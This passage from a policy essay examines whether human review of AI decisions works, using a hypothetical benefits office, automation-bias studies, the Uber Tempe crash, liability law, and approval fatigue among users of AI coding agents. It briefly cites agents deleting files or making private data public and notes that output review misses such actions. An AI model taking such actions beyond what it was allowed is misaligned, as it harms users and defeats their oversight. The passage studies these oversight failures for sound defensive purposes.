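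The experiments may understate people's ability, however. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without learning which answers were correct. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though this estimate is uncertain.

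None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the difference could have another cause. But the explanation is plausible, because people can't learn to recognize when an adviser is unreliable if nobody tells them the outcome. Caseworkers may be in a similar position. They hear about a wrongful refusal only if the applicant appeals, often months later, and may never hear about a wrongful payment. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

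### When review helped

People review better when they have evidence independent of the system's verdict. Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records.

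AI can also help to find that evidence. In many American debt cases, the defendant never replies, and somebody has to check the paperwork before the court rules for the creditor by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives reviewers citations to the documents. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time spent on each requirement fell by over 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt. They generally raised fewer false alarms and did not appear to miss more problems, which suggests that they got better at telling whether there was a problem and did not just become more reluctant to report one.

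That assistant helps a person check a creditor's filing rather than making a decision for the person to check. A similar tool might still help the benefits office. If the software showed caseworkers the payslip that conflicts with a refusal, they could use their 76 seconds to judge the conflict instead of searching for it.

The order of work also matters. A person usually sees the AI's advice before making a final choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines how often people who disagree with the advice accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. The alternative, recommended in the paper's title, is to collect the human and AI judgements independently and then combine them. Berger and colleagues also say that the gains from statistically combining independent judgements are well documented.

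Suppose a caseworker decides all 1,000 claims without seeing the scores and gets 10% of them wrong, with mistakes unrelated to the model's. The caseworker and the model would both be wrong on only about five claims. They would disagree on 140, including 45 of the model's 50 errors. The office would know which claims to check, but someone would still have to resolve all 140 disagreements, and the model would be right in 95 of them. The method would also catch fewer of the model's errors if the same confusing payslips misled both the caseworker and the model.

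### What officials do with scores

Participants in laboratory studies usually have little at stake. Records of overrides in real offices give some idea of how people act when they have supervisors and deadlines.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. At the same rate, caseworkers at the benefits office would change about six scores a day and could fix at most six of the 50 errors. Critics of the Polish scheme said clerks lacked time and feared repercussions. The government abolished the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found that its rules lacked a proper basis in statute.

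The figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, and it doesn't count anything a clerk did before the computer produced the score. If a clerk phrased a question to get a different answer, and therefore a different profile, the record would show no override.

London's police rejected a machine's results much more often during trials of live facial recognition. In a 2019 evaluation, Fussey and Murray counted 42 matches between passers-by and a watchlist. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but four disappeared into the crowd. The officers' review probably removed some false matches, but only eight of the 22 people they stopped had been correctly identified.

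Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of good oversight than a low one.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of doctors who didn't (*P* = 0.81). The notes should have differed if doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, so this is decent evidence that they did not copy on a large scale. It doesn't show whether they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

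### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer can also get worse over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

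The decline is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study observed ordinary practice and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so part of the decline could reflect reduced attention, which might recover faster.

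Most doctors interviewed for the small study *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although they raised loss of skill as a possible risk. Interviews are a weak way to detect loss of skill, because doctors may not notice a skill fading while an AI system makes up for it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had used software for years to automate the accounting of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The firm noticed only after it stopped using the software that its accountants no longer fully understood the work. This is one firm, but the problem matters for any rule that relies on a person to take over. The AI Act expects a deployer to suspend a system that may present a risk. If the benefits office suspended its system after five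 years, it might have three caseworkers who had never decided a claim from the file.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, drew a broader conclusion from the earlier evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The argument has three steps:

1. People are unable to perform the oversight that these policies ask of them.
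2. The policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. They give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.
3. The burden of proof should therefore shift to the agency. Before it adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve that case.

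Much of the newer evidence, including the Pakistani trial and the Joint Research Centre's study, supports the first step. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh et al. (2026) similarly argue that constraints on clinicians prevent them from properly questioning a system's output. They add that a single reviewer, whom oversight models treat as neutral, will miss harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once.

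The main challenge to this step concerns who took part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their own jobs found much weaker automation bias or none. The lung pathology trial and the Allegheny hotline fit this pattern.

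The pattern has exceptions. Dratsch's radiologists were experts rating mammograms, and the tumour-cell experiment also used medical experts. So "unable" is too strong, but it is fair to say that people often fail at oversight and that nobody can predict from a job title whether they will. The three caseworkers are experts with a real task, which counts in their favour, but they have only 76 seconds.

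Green's second step is harder to test because it concerns how politicians and the public react. Some evidence supports it. Aoki (2021) found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they learned that a human was in the loop. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. But proving Green's point would require showing that agencies adopted bad algorithms *because* a human was going to check them. The benefits office might have bought its model anyway to save money, and without an oversight rule it might not have employed any reviewers. Removing a weak safeguard can also make things worse. In Michigan, MIDAS's fraud findings were wrong far more often when no human had reviewed them.

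Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with reducing bias. A caseworker who listens to an applicant may be worth having even if she catches few errors. But her listening does not show that the office's errors are under control, and Green's criticism applies to any claim that they are.

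The third step requires only a weaker version of the first. If human review sometimes improves decisions and sometimes makes them worse, someone has to find out which is true of a particular office. The agency is best placed to do so because it has the files, logs and staff, which an applicant lacks.

The most serious objection is that a burden of proof favours whatever is already in place. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI than without it. If the benefits office's caseworkers got 12% of claims wrong by hand and 8% wrong with the model, applicants would face the higher error rate for the year the office spent preparing evidence and waiting for public approval. This objection is a stronger argument for a quick, cheap test than for no test. It also suggests that the office should have to prove that the new process is better than the old one, not that it is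 free of error.

### Testing for compliance

Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance, describe what such a test might look like under the AI Act. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist drawn from Article 14 to check whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. The benefits office could meet all of these requirements without catching any errors.

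An auditor can test human oversight directly by having overseers monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. An office could also compare two designs, for instance by showing some caseworkers the system's score first and others the case file first.

Tests like these are expensive. They require people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is rarely enough to establish, for example, which kind of explanation helps. A result from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office, and the office's own result may become outdated when the provider updates the model or a caseworker leaves. Some requirements are also hard to measure with either approach. Auditors may disagree about which outputs are unfair, and it is unclear how they would establish that an overseer "remains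 aware" of a bias.

Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. Small businesses, meanwhile, may avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether they comply. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so it would make more sense to require the test whatever the checklist shows for an office whose caseworkers have 76 seconds per claim.

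AESIA's proposal to plant errors would measure how many a caseworker catches, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only hits would give full marks to a caseworker who overturned every claim. The paper recommends including items that are true but surprising, so a tester at the benefits office might add a valid claim from someone with four employers in one month. It also recommends a correction for short tests, in which perfect scores are common and make sensitivity impossible to calculate. The tester adds half a hit to the score and one to the number of errors, so catching five out of five counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

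False alarms are harder to measure than hits because the acceptable rate is so low, about 3.2% for a caseworker who catches 60% of the errors. If the test included only 100 correct claims, a caseworker with a true rate of 3% could easily overturn anywhere from one to six of them. With 950 correct claims, the measured rate would usually fall between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to detect a rate of 10% but not to settle a borderline case.

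A test of 1,000 old claims at normal speed would take the three caseworkers one working day. That seems manageable for an office that makes 1,000 decisions a day, but someone would first have to establish the right answer to each claim, which could take much longer than the test.

The pass mark for a test of human oversight depends on what the overseer is supposed to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI could alone. Even at the first goal, an overseer may fail for lack of time. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Testing whether the driver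 could recognise pedestrians in photographs would not have shown that the warning came too late.

Even the second goal isn't enough for the benefits office, because caseworkers can detect 30 errors and still leave the office with 115. To test the third goal, the office would have to have the same claims decided by the model alone, by caseworkers alone and by the two together, then count the wrong decisions under each arrangement.

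## Who is responsible when the human in the loop fails

Suppose a seasonal worker sends the benefits office an employer's letter explaining a three-month gap in the wage records. The model can't read letters, so it scores the claim as ineligible. A caseworker spends 76 seconds on the file and signs the refusal without opening the letter, and the worker falls behind on the rent. The caseworker made the final mistake, but the office chose to have three people review 1,000 claims a day, and the provider sold it a model that ignores part of the evidence.

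Three ideas from philosophy and social science help to sort out who is responsible when human oversight fails. In a responsibility gap, a system does harm and nobody deserves the blame. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the system takes the blame although they barely controlled it. Meaningful human control is a standard for designing and using a system so that people actually control it and can fairly answer for what it does.

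### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, decide freely and have real alternatives. Under this principle, an operator who uses an ordinary machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

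A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The error is not necessarily a flaw either, since a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

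One solution is to have a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. His argument fits the benefits office rather well, but it doesn't always hold, because an expert can often check a result faster than produce one.

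Still, the office probably doesn't have a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Anyone who knew the error rate could predict about 50 wrong scores a day, even though nobody could have predicted that this particular claim would be one of them. If the caseworkers catch 60% of them, 20 a day get through, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. The manager can foresee that number and reduce it, for instance by hiring more people or by sending every claim with a letter to a slower queue.

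Punishing the manager would not fix other responsibility gaps that may remain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, in moral and public accountability, and in active responsibility. The manager may be culpable for the caseload while nobody can explain the refusal, because the caseworker recorded no reasons and the provider never saw the file. Active responsibility is also missing if it was nobody's job to prevent such errors.

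*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle it. The benefits office case supports the deflationists on blame, but less so on explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb blame, except that this protects the technology at the human's expense.

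One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. French investigators included the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

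Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. Similarly, if a provider specified that a caseworker reviews every score, any wrongful refusal would count as the caseworker's failure, however bad the score was.

A moral crumple zone differs from a scapegoat because it can arise from the structure of a system without anyone intending it. It doesn't arise in every failure. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and partly because months of investigation came before the publicity. By that reasoning,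 the caseworkers are more likely to be blamed, because the letter was in the file, where anyone who looks later can see what they missed.

Overriding the model more often wouldn't necessarily protect human reviewers from blame. According to Htin, social workers who use predictive software face blame for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

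### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics considered it too loose to require only that an operator be "in the kill chain", since that person often has little information and little time. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

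The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would behave differently if these were different. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It performed well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The benefits model also fails to track eligibility if it refuses the seasonal worker with or without the letter, even if it is right about 95% of claims.

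The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the model's engineers know that it ignores letters but assume that the office reads them, while the manager accepts responsibility for refusals but believes that the model considers everything in the file. Each has only half of the required understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap.

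Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but they are responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, if a caseworker had no time to open a letter, the manager who set the caseload can be responsible for the letter going unopened.

Neither condition guarantees good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons the system should track, which matters if the finance ministry wants savings and the caseworkers want fewer wrongful refusals.

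### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, an American agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

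The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's replacement was designed not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

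The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Although the car's alert came only 0.2 seconds before the collision, the driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. But it also called such distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the testing unit had no formal safety plan.

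Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television show and said she was looking at a work messaging program. One of them told the judge that with a single employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal and civil liability both fell on Vasquez and that the law failed to hold the company accountable at all. This is overstated, because Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes.

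There was no responsibility gap in Tempe. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would sometimes fail, and it could have kept the second driver and the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Vasquez could have watched the road. The moral crumple zone fits the case better, since only Vasquez was criminally punished, for a lapse that her employer had made more likely. The fit is imperfect because she could have braked at any time. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

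The car clearly failed the tracking condition, since it did not respond properly to a person crossing the road. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The NTSB found that Vasquez's knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash, so she may have understood both the system and her responsibility for it. If that were enough, a company could satisfy the condition by giving one well-informed person a job that no one could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent this by also asking designers to find out whether people are psychologically able to do what the system requires of them, which may be the most important part of their account in practice.

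Suppose one caseworker at the benefits office behaves like Vasquez, watching television all day and approving every score without looking. About 17 of the 50 daily errors fall to this person. A colleague who caught 60% of errors would have stopped ten of them and missed seven. It would be fair to blame the caseworker for the ten and the office for the seven, but nobody could tell which applicants belonged to which group.

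### Whether more human input makes blame harder to assign

Chiodo and colleagues think that a machine that often asks the human questions faces an unavoidable trade-off, because the process becomes easier to explain but blame becomes harder to assign. Blame is harder to assign because the person's answers change what the machine does next, and its questions change how the person sees the case. If the person only accepts or rejects a finished output, their role is clear but the machine remains opaque.

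They argue for this trade-off informally rather than deriving it from their formal model, which defines neither explanation nor responsibility. But the model offers a way to test it. The machine's program is fixed, so an investigator with a full record of the human answers can rerun the program. Suppose the benefits model always asks the same five yes-or-no questions, and the caseworker wrongly answers that no document explains the wage gap. The investigator changes that answer, and the refusal becomes an approval. This process has more human input than a single click, yet it makes the source of the error easier to find.

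The method doesn't work if later questions depend on earlier answers. Changing the second answer might lead to a third question that the caseworker never saw, and nobody can be sure how they would have answered it. A trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it is therefore plausible for the long, open-ended exchanges that Chiodo and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't apply to every decision. For example, a decision is easy to explain and attribute when a caseworker makes it from the file and writes down the reasons.

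A single click also may not make responsibility clear, because it shows who approved the refusal but not whether the error came from the model, the screen or the caseload. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against blaming the human just because they had the final say.

For cases where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest learning from British asbestos law. Workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not establish whose asbestos had caused it. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure, so an employer with 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. A 2006 statute then let victims recover the full amount from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others.

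A benefits office has no measure like years of asbestos exposure, but a test with planted errors could provide one. If caseworkers miss 20 of 50 errors at 76 seconds per claim and only five at ten minutes, the caseload accounts for 15 of the 20 misses. Extending the asbestos rulings to a lost benefit would be a big step for a court, and some legal scholars already criticise those rulings for resting on public policy instead of legal principle.

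### Who pays

The person blamed for a failure often doesn't have to compensate the victim. Employers generally have to compensate people harmed by their staff's carelessness at work, so the caseworker is unlikely to owe the seasonal worker any money. An overseer is more at risk of being dismissed, losing a licence or, as in Tempe, being prosecuted. The AI Act's fines fall on providers and deployers, but the money doesn't go to the people harmed.

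The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against providers. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A provider is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Htin points out that when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how an AI system caused the harm, the court presumes the link and the company has to rebut it. The victim must still show that the link is likely.

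Under the directive, a provider can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to someone else's mistake. Suppose defective software misses a tumour and a radiologist misses it too. The patient can claim full compensation from the provider, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

The seasonal worker would probably get no compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which make up most of the harm people fear from AI in hiring, lending and benefits. The directive also doesn't make the office liable merely for giving its caseworkers too little time.

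The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people sue careless deployers as well as providers. Claimants would have had access to evidence, and courts would in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's output. But the proposal excluded cases where the system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human act in the usual way. Because the caseworker signed the decision, the directive probably would not have covered the seasonal worker's claim.

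The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims against deployers now depend mainly on national law, although the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, such as an unlawful automated decision.

Htin wants US courts to adapt the law of negligence. Courts there often use the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. If extra caseworkers would cost the benefits office $600 a day and prevent five wrongful refusals daily, each refusal would cost $120 to prevent. The office would then be negligent not to hire them if a wrongful refusal does more than $120 of harm on average. Losing a month's income easily exceeds that, although an American public agency might be immune from such a claim.

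Htin proposes requiring deployers to design the human's role around what people can actually do and to train them for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would monitor and report failures. If AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Htin cites a similar safe harbour in a Texas statute, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that statute, so it doesn't decide private negligence claims.

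This would give victims a better chance than they have now, but a developer could document every step of a framework and still sell its model to an office where caseworkers have 76 seconds. The victim would then have to rely on the deployer's duty and would need the office's records to prove a breach.

### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since both can make a product look good without disclosing its drawbacks. They argue that even the word "loop" misleads, because a decision such as a refused claim doesn't routinely return to where the information came from, the way a controller's instructions do. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence for it. They consider humanwashing likely if no effect is evident.

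The more serious charge is that firms add a human overseer in name only, to deflect blame. Wilson and colleagues base this largely on Green's argument that oversight policies let government agencies avoid accountability. They also point to incentives, including the withdrawn directive's exclusion of systems in which a human played a role. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a harmful combination of medicines that a medical chatbot recommended.

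Chiodo and colleagues draw on ethics consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022, in which developers repeatedly said that a possible failure would be human error and therefore not their responsibility. This is some direct evidence of the attitude, but it doesn't show how many firms add a reviewer in order to avoid blame. Wilson and colleagues call for surveys and workplace observation to find out what people in these roles do.

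Blaming the human can mislead even when the human did fail. In April 2025, two men got firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground although an AI scanner had flagged them for a further check. Early reports suggested human error, and nobody had checked the men with a handheld metal detector. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that many false alarms may have tired the guards and led them to distrust the scanner. If so, "human error" was an accurate explanation, but it left out why the error was likely.

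Those who defend naming a responsible human reply that people need someone to hold to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want "a place to turn to" when something goes wrong. An applicant refused by a computer may have nobody to ask about it, whereas a named caseworker can listen, explain the decision and reopen the claim.

This is a good reason to name someone, but not to blame them. Matthias distinguishes two senses of responsibility: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and being a fair target of reactions such as resentment. A caseworker can be responsible for a claim in the first sense without deserving resentment for a caseload that someone else set. But even to be responsible in the first sense, the caseworker must be able to find out why the model scored the claim as it did. The applicant also needs the caseworker to have the power to change the result.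 *Crisis Governance at the Joints* similarly treats a real way to challenge a decision as part of meaningful human control, and rejects an explanation as a substitute.

The office could name on each refusal both a caseworker who can reopen the claim and the manager who decided how many claims each caseworker reviews. If it were willing to name only the caseworker, applicants would have some reason to suspect that the caseworker was there to take the blame.

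## Human oversight of AI agents

The benefits office's model produces one score for each claim, while an AI agent chooses and takes a series of actions itself to complete a task. Suppose the office replaced the model with an agent that takes about 20 actions per claim, such as fetching wage records, emailing an employer, asking the applicant for a missing payslip and drafting the decision. The three caseworkers would have to oversee 20,000 actions a day, with less than four seconds for each.

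Mistakes accumulate over a long series of steps. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, almost 10% of claims will contain at least one error. Reading the finished decision may not reveal these errors. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a coding agent can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code it produces. Similarly, the agent at the benefits office might reach the correct decision but email an employer about the applicant's claim along the way, and nobody could take that email back.

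### How many approvals one person can give

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. If a caseworker needs two minutes to read a request, compare it with the file and think about what could go wrong, and rests for ten minutes in every hour, a seven-hour day leaves 350 minutes. That is enough for 175 approvals, or about nine claims. The office would need around 115 caseworkers to approve every action, and would still need 29 if each request took only 30 seconds.

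The office could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the caseworkers would share 160 requests a day and have over six minutes for each. But almost half of the actions came from software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If the benefits agent sent one email per claim, the caseworkers would again have about a minute per request.

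The person who approves an agent's actions is often also the person using it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi focus on this double role, in which the user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. For example, a caseworker with 300 claims waiting has an obvious incentive to approve the agent's actions.

### Approval fatigue

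Users who face one request after another may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

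Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At 25 approvals an hour, the benefits office's caseworkers would reach their 50th request two hours into the day.

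The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers for their approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

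Independent research also suggests that many developers approve agents' actions too easily. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%).

Developers who knew about the risks of agents were not more careful when approving their actions. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they can't show what caused the difference. But they give reason to doubt rules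 that rely on making overseers aware of a danger, as Article 14 does with automation bias.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight, since 17% of them occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

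Other research casts doubt on how much people watch agents as they work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely monitored it in real time. When reviewing, they took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or assuming that code was correct because it passed tests. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and these developers mostly delegated small tasks, which made it easier to do without monitoring. In Wu and colleagues' later survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

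### Whether using agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. This would be a more serious problem than fatigue from approving requests, from which a person may recover overnight.

They first argue that agents need oversight while they are running. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, nobody can list every possible sequence of steps in advance, and people who review only the output miss some errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which agents deleted files or made private data public. Checking the result can therefore come too late, but a person doesn't necessarily have to watch every run, because an organisation can also limit what the agent can do. The benefits office, for example, could block emails to employers altogether.

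This oversight demands a great deal of the user. To judge a request properly, the user has to understand the task, remember what the agent has already done, follow its plan and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

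The argument depends most on the claim that using AI weakens these abilities. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of lost skill in other fields, such as the decline among Polish colonoscopists, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. For agents in particular, they rely heavily on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. The developers in that study described feeling distant from code they hadn't written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 12 of whom worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

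This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Worrying about a decline doesn't show that one occurred, and a single interview can't show how someone's ability has changed. Anthropic's experiment did measure a decline, but it happened within one session, so it looks more like tiredness than lost skill. A better test would be to follow, for a year, people who supervise agents and regularly measure how many planted errors they catch.

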